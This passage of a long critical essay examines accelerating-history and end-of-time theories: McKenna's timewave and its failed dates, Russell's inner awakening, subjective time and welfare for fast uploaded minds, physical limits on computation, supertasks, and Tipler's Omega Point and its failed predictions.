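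Watkins raises another difficulty, which would remain even if the 384 numbers were perfect. The wave's basic unit is the Earth's day, yet McKenna applied the wave to the formation of stars and galaxies, long before the Earth existed. The day has also grown longer, because the tides slow the Earth's rotation. It lasted about 22 hours when the first animals appeared.

### After the failed date

McKenna died in 2000, before his predicted date, and may not have believed in it. Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing About 2012 Prophecy?* (2012) recounts a 1999 conversation in which the science writer John Horgan asked him whether he really expected the apocalypse on 21 December 2012. McKenna hesitated and said no. He described the date as "a prediction of an unpredictable event", which might be an intelligent computer, a time machine, an alien spaceship or an asteroid.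 He had also told Watkins that the theory was worth spreading even if it was false, because people who expected a great change in 2012 would be more likely to bring one about.

In January 2014 Meyer proposed a new date for the zero point. He took the attacks of 11 September 2001 as the most novel event in living memory and looked for large falls in the last twenty years of the wave. The three deepest begin 1,536, 3,136 and 6,144 days before the zero point, so matching them to the attacks would put it in November 2005, April 2010 or July 2018. He chose 8 July 2018 because the other dates had already passed.

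In the same article, Meyer looked for two events that could be echoes of each other at a scale of 64 to 1. The assassinations of Julius Caesar and Kennedy seemed a good pair, but they implied that history had ended on 28 September 1995, so Meyer concluded that they were not echoes. Searching this way will always produce a date that nobody has yet disproved, because it discards all the others. When July 2018 passed too, Meyer accepted that there was no evidence for any particular end date, and that without one the theory can neither explain nor predict anything.

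### Russell's inner awakening

Peter Russell, a British writer on consciousness, discusses McKenna's wave sympathetically in *Singularities*, a chapter of his book *Waking Up in Time*, but calls it only one possible model. His own sequence runs from the Big Bang through the first life, nervous systems, mammals and early humans to farming, cities, industry and computers. He estimates that each development took between a tenth and a quarter as long as the one before, and expects the intervals to shrink from decades to years to months.

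He uses the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … to show that infinitely many intervals can fit into a finite time. The series approaches 1, not 2 as he says. It would approach 2 if it started with 1, but his point holds either way because both sums are finite.

Russell's ratios cause problems if we use them to calculate an endpoint, which he doesn't do. Suppose industry began in 1750 and the computer age in 1950, an interval of 200 years. If each later interval were a quarter as long as the one before, they would total 67 years and end in 2017. With a ratio of one tenth, they would have ended in 1972, decades before he wrote.

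Russell admits that his choice of stages is "somewhat arbitrary" and that a different choice would give different ratios. He also asks how anyone could decide whether the photocopier was as significant as the printing press. Over the years he fitted many kinds of curve to many sets of data. None fit exactly, but nearly all went vertical, some in the near future and others a century or two ahead. He takes this agreement as evidence, but he doesn't publish the data or say which curves he tried. Hyperbolas always go vertical and exponentials never do, so the result may depend mostly on which formulas he preferred.

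Russell concludes from these curves that all of humanity's future evolution could fit into "a century or so, or less". Most of it would be an ever faster inner awakening, and he thinks this "spiritual singularity" could come before any technological one. Its advantage over the speed explosion is that nobody has to wait for factories. But it requires human minds to change at a rate without limit while their brains still run at ordinary speed. As evidence that this is possible, Russell cites reports from some people who came close to death that they saw their whole lives in a second or so. These reports rely on memory, so they can't show how much the person experienced in that second.

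Such an awakening seems hard to check directly. Awareness has no unit, so we couldn't tell whether it was growing ten times as fast as last year, let alone infinitely fast. We could look for outward effects instead. Russell expects people to become less attached to material things, so they should start to buy less. We can also count the people who take up practices meant to cultivate awareness. Richard Nahin and colleagues found that the share of American adults who meditate rose from 7.5 percent in 2002 to 17.3 percent in 2022. That share grew rapidly, but it can't exceed 100 percent, and many people meditate to relieve stress or pain.

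Russell doesn't propose any such measure. Without one, a believer could claim that the awakening is well under way, or even that it happened on 21 December 2012, and no survey could prove them wrong.

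## Subjective time and how far it can be compressed

A mind running on a computer would leave a better record of its experience than the near-death reports Russell cites, because anyone could count its computational steps. Suppose an uploaded mind needs 10^16 operations for each second of experience, which is Kurzweil's estimate for the brain and the upper end of the range in Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). A computer that performs 10^16 operations a second would run it at human speed, and one that performs 10^22 would run it a million times faster, so it would experience a year in about 31.5 seconds.

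Subjective time in this sense is the number of steps a mind has completed, divided by the number it needs for one second of ordinary thought. This measure works well for comparing one program on two computers, but badly for comparing two different programs. An inefficient program might take a thousand steps to complete a thought that a better one completes in ten, but the extra steps would hardly make its life a hundred times longer. Counting thoughts instead of steps avoids this problem, but nobody has a rule for where one thought ends and the next begins.

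### A million times faster

To a mind running a million times faster than a brain, the outside world would seem almost motionless:

| Event | Clock time | How long it would seem |
|---|---|---|
| light travels 300 metres | a millionth of a second | 1 second |
| a message goes from London to New York and back | 0.07 seconds | 19 hours |
| a person says "good morning" | 1 second | 12 days |
| a message goes to the Moon and back | 2.6 seconds | 1 month |
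| a bacterium divides | 20 minutes | 38 years |
| a factory makes a batch of chips | 3 months | 250,000 years |
| a message goes to the nearest star and back | 8.5 years | 8.5 million years |

People converse comfortably as long as the line adds no more than about a fifth of a second of delay. The fast mind could therefore talk in real time only with equally fast partners within about 30 metres. Ordinary computers would also seem a million times slower. A 3-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 3 kilohertz, and a gigabit connection would seem to deliver a thousand bits a second, about the speed of an early 1980s modem.

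*On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces a milder example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and would watch a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for several hours. The estimate for the teacup is a little too long, since a fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter.

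Fast minds could travel to the stars without experiencing the whole wait, by running more slowly or by pausing until the ship arrived. Thinking faster doesn't necessarily make anyone less patient, and a mind that expects to live for billions of subjective years may plan further ahead than we do. Smart predicts that fast minds would turn inward instead of travelling, but even if most communities of them stayed at home, a single community that wanted to leave would be enough to start settling the galaxy.

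### From steps to experience

A faster upload completes more steps per second. Whether it also has more experience per second is a separate question, as is whether each second of its life is worth more.

The usual argument for more experience starts from functionalism, the view that a mind depends on the pattern of its processing and not on the material that carries it out. Hutter accepts this view and expects both fast and slow uploads to be conscious. If an upload has a year of experience at normal speed, the same steps in the same order should produce the same experience when run in 31.5 seconds. A simulated clock would tick just as often between the upload's thoughts.

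All this assumes that a computer can be conscious. In early 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 experts in AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields. The median respondent gave a 90 percent probability that computer systems with subjective experience are possible in principle. Many of the respondents work on digital minds, and people who doubt that such minds are possible are less likely to choose that work.

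Functionalists also have to decide whether clock time matters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) quotes a puzzle from the philosopher Derek Shiller in which a computation is paused for a thousand years halfway through an experience. Either the experience stretches over the whole interval or the subject feels nothing during it. Someone who measures subjective time in computational steps will say that the subject feels nothing and never notices the pause. That seems right for a single long pause, but a digital computer also pauses between steps, so experience would have to continue across countless gaps.

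The same article describes the view that correct timing is part of some computing tasks. A robot that works out where to put its hand only after the ball has passed has failed to catch it. If consciousness is a task of this kind, changing its speed might change the experience. The article treats this view as a refinement of functionalism, not a refutation. The view is also less of a problem for an upload in a virtual world, because the simulated ball speeds up along with the simulated hand.

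### Evidence from people and animals

In *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen separates judged duration from felt duration. Somebody who is in pain for six minutes but believes it was five has still had six minutes of pain, so a belief about duration can't be what matters. Felt duration is supposed to be part of the experience itself, and Mogensen examines two theories of what it could be.

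One theory is that time seems to slow down in accidents because thoughts speed up while perception does not, so outside events seem slow by comparison. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. An experiment with people in frightening free falls fits the theory, since they could not see faster changes than usual. An upload whose whole world sped up with it would have no such mismatch and would feel that time was passing normally. The feeling of slowness is therefore a poor guide to how much experience a mind has.

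The other theory divides experience into frames, like a film, so that a mind with more frames per second has more subjective time. Some animals see faster than we do. People see a flickering light as steady at about 60 flashes a second, a pied flycatcher at 146, and flies and honeybees at 200 to 350. A report summarized in Rethink Priorities' *The subjective experience of time* estimates a 70 percent chance that species differ in subjective time in ways that matter morally. Flicker tests are weak evidence of such differences, however, because a high-speed camera can separate thousands of flashes a second without experiencing any of them.

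Even if both theories are correct, very different minds are still hard to compare. Mogensen likens the comparison to asking whether more charge has flowed through a wire than water through a pipe.

### Is a faster life worth more?

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people. They argue that if such a mind lives thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, the well-being added by the extra life should be measured in subjective years. They cite a discussion by Bostrom and Yudkowsky in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. This matters in practice because the electricity that keeps one person alive for an hour might give an upload a century of subjective time.

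*The Subject in Subjective Time* defends subjective time but criticizes as hasty a common argument for it, that we should measure time from the inside because we measure happiness and suffering that way. Duration is also a measure of how much of an experience there is, which may not depend on how the experience feels.

A better argument is a thought experiment about a woman called Simone. Probes record everything that happens in her nervous system throughout her life. After her death, researchers use the recordings to simulate her life several times, once in under an hour and once over decades. Every run contains the same experiences in the same order, so each seems to contain the same amount of pleasure and pain.

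Mogensen rejects this conclusion. The runs are indistinguishable only if we match their moments by subjective time. If we match them by the clock, ten minutes into the fast run Simone may be at school, while ten minutes into the slow one she is a newborn. Choosing either method assumes the answer. Showing that the moments can be matched in some way isn't enough either. Suppose one mind feels a constant pain for one second and another feels the same pain for two. We can pair each moment of the short pain with the moment twice as far into the long one, and each pair will feel alike, but two seconds of pain are surely worse than one.

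In the post *Pleasure and pain are discrete*, Pruss (2016) uses a similar case. Alice feels unchanging pleasure for one hour, Bob feels the same pleasure for two hours, and Chuck has Bob's whole stream of experience in one hour. If speed makes no difference, Chuck's life is as good as Bob's, which is twice as good as Alice's. But Chuck and Alice both live for one hour and feel the same pleasure at every moment of it. The puzzle disappears if pleasure comes in separate units, as Pruss proposes, because Chuck then gets twice as many units as Alice in the hour.

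This solution suits digital minds, since computers work in separate steps. The two-second pain takes twice as many steps as the one-second pain, so someone who counts steps can call it worse without referring to clock time. Mogensen objects that a model of computation that leaves out time must be an incomplete account of consciousness, but even if it is, that doesn't show that value depends on clock time.

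He also doubts that the frame theory could support very large differences. Suppose each frame of pain lasts a fixed time and unconscious gaps separate the frames. A higher frame rate can then add pain only by filling the gaps, so if each gap is as long as a frame, the pain can at most double. A millionfold difference would require us to be conscious for only a millionth of our waking lives. This limit doesn't apply if frames have no length, because then we can only count them, and twice as many frames would mean twice as much pain.

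Measuring by the clock also has a strange result. A subjective hour of an upload's torture, run so slowly that it took a thousand years, would count as far worse than a subjective century of torture run in an afternoon. Counting steps therefore seems the better measure for comparing one program at two speeds.

### Inside and outside the explosion

Hutter asks what a speed explosion would be like for the minds taking part, whom he calls insiders, and for ordinary people watching, the outsiders.

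If faster computers speed up a whole virtual world evenly, the insiders notice nothing unless they can see outside. They would then see people there slow down but not become less intelligent. In Yudkowsky's series of doublings, insiders would see computers improve at the familiar pace forever, while the outside world slowed to a halt. Hutter compares this to a black hole in reverse. An astronaut falling into a black hole crosses its edge after a finite time on her own watch, while a distant observer sees her slow down and never cross it.

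Outsiders would lose track quickly. For a while they could record the virtual world and replay it in slow motion, falling further behind, but eventually their recording equipment would be too slow. Insiders would also have good reasons to compress their data, and perfectly compressed data looks like random noise. Hutter thinks outsiders might measure only something like the temperature of the machine and would no longer connect it with intelligence.

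Outsiders would be safe only if the explosion went inward, turning a fixed amount of matter into ever better computers. If it went outward and kept converting more matter, they would have to compete with faster minds for resources and would probably lose.

Insiders might therefore not notice an explosion, and outsiders couldn't recognise one. Like Chalmers, Hutter separates a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion, and he doesn't conclude that nothing would have happened. If the extra computing power went into running more minds instead of faster ones, no individual would speed up.

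His even acceleration leaves out the factories. Unless manufacturing sped up as much as thought, insiders would see hardware progress stop almost completely.

### Energy limits speed

Physics puts a limit on the number of steps per second however good the engineering is. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, derive the limit from quantum mechanics. A computing step has to take the machine from one state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from it, as Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, explain. In quantum mechanics, a changing state is a mixture of parts with different energies, and each part oscillates at a rate proportional to its energy. The state becomes fully distinguishable from its starting point only when the parts have drifted far enough out of step to cancel. If the average energy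 above the lowest possible level is E, this takes at least

t = h/4E,

where h is Planck's constant, about 6.6 × 10^−34 joule seconds. An equal mixture of a part with no energy and a part with energy 2E reaches this limit exactly.

Earlier results limited the speed only by the spread of energies in the mixture, which can be very large even when the average is small. Margolus and Levitin showed that the average energy also limits the speed. They also showed that a machine that passes through a long series of different states can go only half as fast as one that switches between two. One extra joule therefore adds at most about 3 × 10^33 steps per second.

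In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, a physicist and engineer at MIT, applies the limit to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass became usable energy, the laptop would have 9 × 10^16 joules, by E = mc², and could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Lloyd uses the limit for switching between two states, so the maximum for a long calculation would be half as large. Dividing the energy among more processors doesn't raise the total, because each one then runs more slowly.

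A leading AI chip performs roughly 10^16 low-precision operations a second, which is also Hutter's upper figure for the brain. Reaching the limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations a second would take about 115 doublings, or about 107 if each arithmetic operation counts as a few hundred logical steps. At one doubling every two years, 115 doublings would take 230 years. In Yudkowsky's series, they would finish 3 × 10^−27 seconds before the four-year endpoint, so the limit would keep the speed finite but barely shorten the four years.

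*Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* argues that gravity sets limits a thousand times lower than Lloyd's for parallel computing and a billion times lower for serial computing. These limits would remove about 10 and 30 of the 115 doublings, respectively.

### Memory, heat and size

With all its mass converted to energy, the ultimate laptop would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. He estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter, storing one bit on each atomic nucleus, might perform 10^40 operations per second, about 80 doublings above the chip's speed.

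Memory has a separate limit, the Bekenstein bound. A region of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is h/2π and c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre, this comes to about 10^42 bits, though Lloyd estimates the usable memory at only 2 × 10^31 bits. A closed machine with finite memory has a finite number of possible states, so it must eventually return to one it has been in before. If it follows fixed rules, it then repeats itself for ever. An endless life that doesn't repeat therefore needs memory that keeps growing.

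Heat is a more immediate problem. Von Neumann guessed that every logical operation must give off a minimum amount of heat, but Rolf Landauer showed that this is true only of operations that lose information. Erasing one bit at temperature T gives off at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature. An upload running a million times faster than a brain, at 10^22 operations per second and one erased bit per operation, would need at least 29 watts. With today's chips, which use roughly 10^−13 joules per operation, it would need a gigawatt, the output of a large power station.

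In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle avoid erasing anything by working in reversible steps. Real machines make mistakes, though, and correcting a mistake means erasing information. Lloyd calculates that his laptop would overheat unless it made fewer than one error in ten billion operations. Even at that rate, it would have to take in and give off 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

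Total operations per second also exaggerate how fast a single mind could run, because the parts of a mind have to exchange signals. A signal takes roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain, while light crosses ten centimetres in a third of a nanosecond. A mind ten centimetres across that needed as many crossings per thought as we do could run about 30 million times faster than a brain. The laptop could use the rest of its capacity only to run more minds.

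Signals take less time to cross a smaller machine. Lloyd's most extreme case is a kilogram compressed into a black hole, which would hold about 4 × 10^16 bits. It would evaporate in 10^−19 seconds, but might perform 10^32 operations first. At 10^16 operations per subjective second, that is about 300 million years of thought, which is long but still finite. Nobody knows whether anyone could program a black hole, even in principle.

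### Could anyone finish an infinite task?

A mind with finite energy can go through only finitely many distinct states in a finite time. Under known physics, an uploaded mind therefore could not live endless years in two hours. Philosophers also ask whether the idea makes sense.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supertasks* (2016) describes the best-known objection, which J. F. Thomson published in 1954. Someone switches a lamp off, switches it on after a minute, off after another half minute, on after another quarter minute, and so on. All the switching is over after two minutes. The lamp can't then be on, because every time the person switched it on, they later switched it off. It can't be off either, because they always switched it back on. Thomson concluded that the task is impossible.

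Paul Benacerraf replied in 1962 that the instructions specify the lamp's state at every moment before the two minutes are up, but not at the two-minute mark itself. The lamp could be on or off then without contradicting anything that happened earlier. John Earman and John Norton later described a metal ball that bounces on a metal plate, each bounce taking half as long as the last. If contact with the plate completes the lamp's circuit, the lamp flashes infinitely often and ends up on, because the ball comes to rest on the plate. If contact breaks the circuit instead, the lamp ends up off.

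Benacerraf's reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves the story of the endless upload incomplete. The upload has no last thought before the two hours end, so if it changes its mind about something every subjective year, its history doesn't determine what it believes afterwards.

Its memories would be just as strange. In a puzzle by the mathematician John Littlewood, someone repeatedly puts ten numbered balls into a jar and takes out the one with the lowest number. The jar gets fuller at every step, but after infinitely many steps it is empty, because ball 1 comes out at the first step, ball 2 at the second, and so on. Similarly, if lost memories never return, an upload that gained ten memories a year and lost its oldest one would remember more each year, but after infinitely many years it would have no memory of any particular year.

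### Endless time on another path

Relativity allows a different arrangement, in which nobody has to think faster. Proper time, the time a traveller's own clock measures, depends on the traveller's path through spacetime. In some possible spacetimes, one path lasts for an infinite proper time, and a traveller on another path can receive signals from every point on it within a finite proper time. Physicists call these *Malament-Hogarth spacetimes*.

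Suppose Bob takes the endless path with a computer, and Alice takes the short one. Bob's computer tests Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, by checking 4, 6, 8 and so on. If it finds an exception, Bob sends a signal. If Alice reaches the point by which any signal from Bob would have arrived and has heard nothing, she knows the conjecture is true. Bob has lived through endless time at ordinary speed, while Alice may have aged only a few hours, so she gets the result of an infinite calculation without any extra experience.

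Gábor Etesi and István Németi propose using a rotating black hole for this purpose in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in. *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009) explains that the inner horizon of such a black hole has the required property in the equations. The observer would reach this horizon after a finite time and could by then have received signals from the computer's entire future.

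Real black holes probably don't work this way. Light from an endless future would arrive within a finite time, so its energy would rise without limit and would probably destroy the observer or the inner horizon. Black holes also evaporate, so the outside path isn't endless. The computer would need parts that last forever and memory that keeps growing to hold ever larger numbers.

Other examples avoid the problem with the light but have other problems. In one, time loops back on itself, and in another, spacetime has holes. *The extent of computation in Malament-Hogarth spacetimes* points out that none of these spacetimes is "globally hyperbolic", which roughly means that even a complete description of the universe at one time doesn't determine everything that happens later. All of them also contain naked singularities, places that an observer can see where the known laws fail. Penrose conjectured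 that no physically reasonable spacetime contains one, and if he is right, Alice will never get her answer.

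## Tipler's Omega Point: endless experience in a finite time

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, developed the most detailed physical theory of how endless experience could fit into a finite time. In his theory, the universe collapses and the minds in it think faster and faster, so they live through endless subjective time before the collapse ends. He calls the end of the collapse the Omega Point, Teilhard's term for the final convergence of consciousness.

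The ideal computer that Alan Turing described in 1936 has unlimited memory and running time. In *Cosmological Limits on Computation* (1986), Tipler asked what a universe would have to be like to contain a real one. He concluded that it must be closed, with a finite volume but no edge, like the surface of a sphere with one more dimension. It must also end in a single point, in a technical sense that concerns communication. In the same year, he and the cosmologist John Barrow developed the idea at length in *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. They also proposed a "final anthropic principle", which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. The writer Martin Gardner called it the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle". The principle is only a postulate, and we can examine the physics without it.

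In *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, Tipler (1989) sets three conditions for life to last forever. Information processing must continue until the end of time along at least one history. The total amount of information processed, counting only results that can reach that history, must be infinite. Memory must grow without limit, so that life never has to repeat itself.

These conditions can be met only if several premises hold. The universe has to stop expanding and recollapse. Life has to spread through all of it by about the time the collapse begins, and then steer the collapse. The collapse has to be uneven, because the unevenness supplies energy. All parts of the universe have to stay in contact, and computers have to keep working as the temperature rises without limit.

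### Counting the steps

By Landauer's limit on the energy cost of erasing a bit, a computer that uses power P at temperature T can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits a second. The total between now and the end is therefore at most

N = ∫ P/(kT ln 2) dt.

For Tipler, endless thought is possible only if this integral is infinite. One watt is enough to erase about 3.5 × 10^20 bits a second at room temperature, but only about 10^13 at ten billion degrees. A collapsing universe keeps getting hotter, so no fixed store of energy would be enough, and the power has to rise faster than the temperature.

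If an upload runs at human speed one second before the end, and its speed is inversely proportional to the time left, then each halving of the time left adds the same 0.69 seconds of experience. The time left halves infinitely many times before the end, so the total experience is infinite.

A speed of one divided by the square root of the time left also becomes infinite, but it gives the upload only two seconds in all. The table compares both cases with a faster rise:

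| Speed with time τ left | Each halving of τ adds | Experience up to the Planck time | Experience up to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√τ | 0.71 times as much as the last | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 1/τ | as much as the last | 100 seconds | infinite |
| 1/τ² | twice as much as the last | 6 × 10^35 years | infinite |

The Planck time, about 5 × 10^−44 seconds, is the scale below which physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't have. Halving one second 144 times is enough to reach it.

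The middle row is a natural guess for a collapse. The total energy of the radiation doubles each time its temperature doubles. If life could turn a constant share of the new energy into work, every doubling of the temperature would allow the same number of steps. A civilisation that entered the last second thinking much faster than people would get more than 100 seconds of experience, but still only about a hundred times what it would get in one second at its starting speed. The rest of its endless life would have to happen after the Planck time. Tipler knew about this problem, and he argued in his 1992 paper *The ultimate fate of life in universes which undergo inflation* that quantum gravity would let life grow more complex without limit at sizes below the Planck length, but only if a particular boundary condition holds for the whole universe.

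### An uneven collapse

Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, explains the energy supply using the Taub universe, a model that shrinks in one direction and stays the same size in the other two. Only radiation travelling along the shrinking direction gains energy. By the time the universe has halved in that direction, the radiation along it is twice as hot as the rest, and an ideal engine running between the two could convert up to half the heat it absorbs into work. The difference in the rate of collapse between directions is called *shear*, and Tipler calculates that it can supply unlimited energy as the universe shrinks towards zero size.

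An uneven collapse also helps with communication. If the universe shrank equally in all directions, light could not cross it in the time left, and any two places, however close together, would eventually lose contact, even the two halves of a brain. An *event horizon* is a boundary from beyond which signals can never reach an observer. Without event horizons, every place can exchange signals with every other until the end. Under Penrose's definition of the boundary of spacetime, all histories then count as ending at a single point, as Tipler's theory requires.

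Tipler takes the method for removing horizons from the American physicist Charles Misner. The universe first collapses in only one direction. By the time it has shrunk about 70-fold in that direction, light has circled it along the same direction. The universe then becomes rounder and collapses in a second direction, then in a third. If this cycle repeats infinitely often, light circles the universe infinitely often in every direction, and no horizons remain. Misner had suggested such a series for the beginning of the universe but gave it up when he realised how unlikely it was, since a universe would nearly always shrink in all directions at once.

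Tipler replies that life would make the unlikely series happen. The collapse is chaotic, so small changes grow into large ones, and small pushes in the right places could redirect the whole universe. *The Ultimate Future of the Universe* cites work by the mathematician James Yorke and colleagues on controlling chaotic systems in this way. Their method is sound, but an experimenter in a laboratory can measure the system quickly and correct it many times. The engineers of the collapse would have to coordinate their pushes across a universe that a signal could circle only about once in each stage.

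Known physics would also fail after relatively few cycles. If the average size of the universe shrinks 70-fold in every full cycle and its temperature rises in proportion, only about seventeen cycles fit between today's temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and the Planck temperature, about 10^32 degrees. As with the count of steps, the infinitely many remaining cycles come after that point.

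Life must also start steering on time. In a closed universe that contains mostly matter, light that left at the Big Bang reaches the far side when the expansion stops. Life that leaves Earth at nearly the speed of light would arrive soon afterwards. In a universe dominated by radiation, light would cover only half the distance by then, and life would arrive too late to take control.

### Heat and memory

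If the collapse resembled the Big Bang in reverse, the universe would be at about ten billion degrees one second before the end, hot enough to break up atomic nuclei. About a hundred-thousandth of a second before the end, protons and neutrons would break up too. Any computer would then have to consist of elementary particles and gravity. The Oxford physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, admits that nobody can currently say whether either has states suitable for computing.

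Engineers have built computers from gears, valves and silicon, and there is no general reason why something stranger couldn't work too. But every working computer has parts that hold their state long enough for other parts to read it. Tipler proposes storing information in waves that travel round the universe, though he hasn't shown that such waves could carry out a calculation while the universe collapses. Even a working design would soon fail as the universe heats up, and life would have to replace it infinitely many times.

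A more precise dispute concerns memory. The Bekenstein bound has a second form, in which the maximum memory is proportional to a region's surface area instead of its energy multiplied by its radius. The cosmologists George Ellis and David Coule applied this form to the collapsing universe. The amount of memory the universe can hold would then shrink to nothing as the universe does, whereas Tipler needs it to grow.

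Tipler answers in his paper *Genesis* that the area form applies only where there are event horizons. If it applied to a collapse without them, the universe would have to lose entropy once it reached about 6 × 10^17 degrees, violating the second law of thermodynamics. He therefore uses the energy form, which lets memory grow if the energy rises fast enough.

His reply is reasonable, but it assumes that life has already removed the horizons. It also sets a demanding condition, that the uneven collapse must add energy faster than an even one would. In an even collapse, the energy of radiation doubles when the radius halves, so their product stays the same and memory doesn't grow. Bekenstein also derived the energy form for isolated objects with weak gravity, and a universe about to collapse to a point meets neither condition.

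Lloyd (2002) estimated that the number of operations an ordinary closed universe could perform in its lifetime is at most about the square of the ratio of that lifetime to the Planck time. For a universe that lasts 100 billion years, this is roughly 10^123. Tipler's infinite total therefore depends on his steered collapse, since recollapse by itself allows only a finite number of operations.

### Resurrection and God

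Tipler also argues that life near the end would bring back the dead. He regards a person as a program running on a brain, so a perfect simulation of the program would be that person, alive again. Light from the past still carries some information about everyone who has lived, although Tipler admits that he can't say how much of it life could recover. If it isn't enough, life could simulate every possible human being. He estimates that there are 10^1,000,000 possible sets of human genes, and that each brain could hold any of 2^(10^15) sets of memories. Those numbers are finite, so a civilisation with infinite computing power would eventually simulate every combination. *The Tiplerian Scenario*, Sandberg's outline of the theory, places this resurrection between 10^−10^10 and 10^−10^123 seconds before the end, both far shorter than the Planck time.

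Infinite computing power would make such a simulation possible, provided that computers can run minds, but it wouldn't give anyone a reason to run one. Tipler argues that the simulation would come to need only a tiny share of the available resources, and that survival near the end would require cooperation, which usually goes with altruism. But a simulated hell would take no more computing power than a simulated heaven. Deutsch compares Tipler with a medieval master builder who foresees modern engineering. The builder would be right about our technology, but he would confidently predict cathedrals a mile high because he misjudged what we want.

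It's also doubtful whether the simulated people would be us. The philosopher Antony Flew criticized religious ideas of resurrection, arguing that punishing or rewarding a replica of a dead man would be as unfair as punishing one twin for what the other did. Tipler answers that twins have different memories, while a perfect replica runs the same program, and that the law treats a copied program as the original. Copyright law does treat them as the same work, but different things can still happen to two running copies. Tipler himself suggests making several simulations of one person and giving each a different afterlife, and these could hardly all be the same person. The exhaustive method would also produce many people who never lived, with no sign of which ones did.

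An infinite amount of experience doesn't guarantee endless life for any individual. Tipler estimates that a human brain can store about a thousand years of experience. Someone who wanted new experiences forever would need a memory that kept growing, and Tipler thinks this would amount to merging with the larger mind. A civilisation could also use its infinitely many steps for an endless series of new people, each with a finite life.

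Tipler identifies the Omega Point with God. Life would fill the universe and so be omnipresent, control all matter and energy and so be omnipotent, and have infinite information and so be omniscient. But infinite information needn't be complete, just as an endless list of even numbers leaves out every odd number. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, whose questions to scientists Tipler had set out to answer in 1989, is more sympathetic. In *Breaking a Taboo*, he credits Tipler with breaking a taboo by dealing with God and immortality as a physicist.

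Deutsch objects that no being would know anything at the Omega Point, because nothing physical exists there. Saying "the Omega Point knows X" can only mean that somebody learns X before the end and nobody later forgets it. At every moment before the end, people's knowledge would be finite and contain many mistakes. Tipler replies that the square root of 2 is also only a limit of fractions, yet it is as real as they are. This answers the objection that a limit is nothing at all, but a limit can lack properties that the members of its series have. Just as the square root of 2 is not a fraction, the limit of a series of thinking beings need not think.

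### From hypothesis to law of nature

In 1989 Tipler still called himself an atheist and wrote that there was no experimental evidence for his theory. He recommended it as a working hypothesis for its beauty, arguing that every other theory of the future ends with the extinction of everything we care about. In *Colonising the Galaxies*, the philosopher Graham Oppy observes that the theory seems beautiful mainly because it would satisfy common human desires. Physicists do prefer beautiful theories, but they usually call a theory beautiful because it explains a lot with a few simple principles.

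Five years later, *The Physics of Immortality* described theology as a branch of physics. In a 1994 *Nature* review, Ellis called it "a masterpiece of pseudoscience". Tipler (2007) went further in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, arguing that the known laws of physics require life to survive until the end of time. His argument starts from *unitarity*, the rule in quantum mechanics that the present state of the universe determines both its past and its future, so that information is never lost.

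Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes slowly evaporate and seemed to show that the information in them disappears. Tipler infers that no black hole can have time to evaporate completely, so the universe must recollapse. If event horizons remained during the collapse, the Bekenstein bound would force entropy to fall to zero, violating the second law of thermodynamics, so there can be no event horizons. Tipler argues that a collapse without horizons is infinitely improbable unless life steers it, and concludes that life must be present at the collapse.

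Each step is open to challenge. At a conference at Windsor Castle, the astronomer Martin Rees told Tipler that many physicists, including himself, did not accept Hawking's proof that information is lost. Tipler answered that all other solutions need new laws of physics, while his needs only general relativity. Hawking later changed his mind, in 2004, and calculations since 2019 suggest that the information escapes in the black hole's radiation. If so, black holes can evaporate without breaking unitarity, and the first step fails.

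*Closed Universes With Black Holes But No Event Horizons*, by Tipler, Graber and colleagues, constructs a mathematical model of a universe that contains black holes but ends in an Omega Point. The model shows that the two are compatible, but not that our universe is like the model. The last step of the argument, that intelligent beings must arrive to prevent known laws from contradicting each other, is weaker still. If those laws gave contradictory results under conditions that nobody has tested, most physicists would conclude that one of the laws fails there.

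The physicist Lawrence Krauss reviewed Tipler's next book, *The Physics of Christianity*, for *New Scientist* in 2007 under the title "More dangerous than nonsense". He complained that Tipler treats open questions as settled. Nobody has a complete theory of particles or an established theory of quantum gravity, and nobody knows why the universe's expansion is accelerating or why there is more matter than antimatter.

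### Failed predictions and a faster expansion

Tipler deserves credit for making predictions that experiments could refute. He derived them from the conditions that life would need to move its information out of ordinary matter before the heat destroyed it:

| Quantity | Prediction in 1994 | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| mass of the top quark | 165 to 205 GeV | about 173 GeV |
| mass of the Higgs boson | 200 to 240 GeV | about 125 GeV |
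| Hubble constant, the present expansion rate | at most 45 km/s per megaparsec | 67 to 73 |

The successful prediction was not very risky. When Tipler wrote the book, experiments had already narrowed the top quark's mass to between about 110 and 200 GeV, and his range covered roughly two fifths of that span. The other two predictions failed by wide margins.

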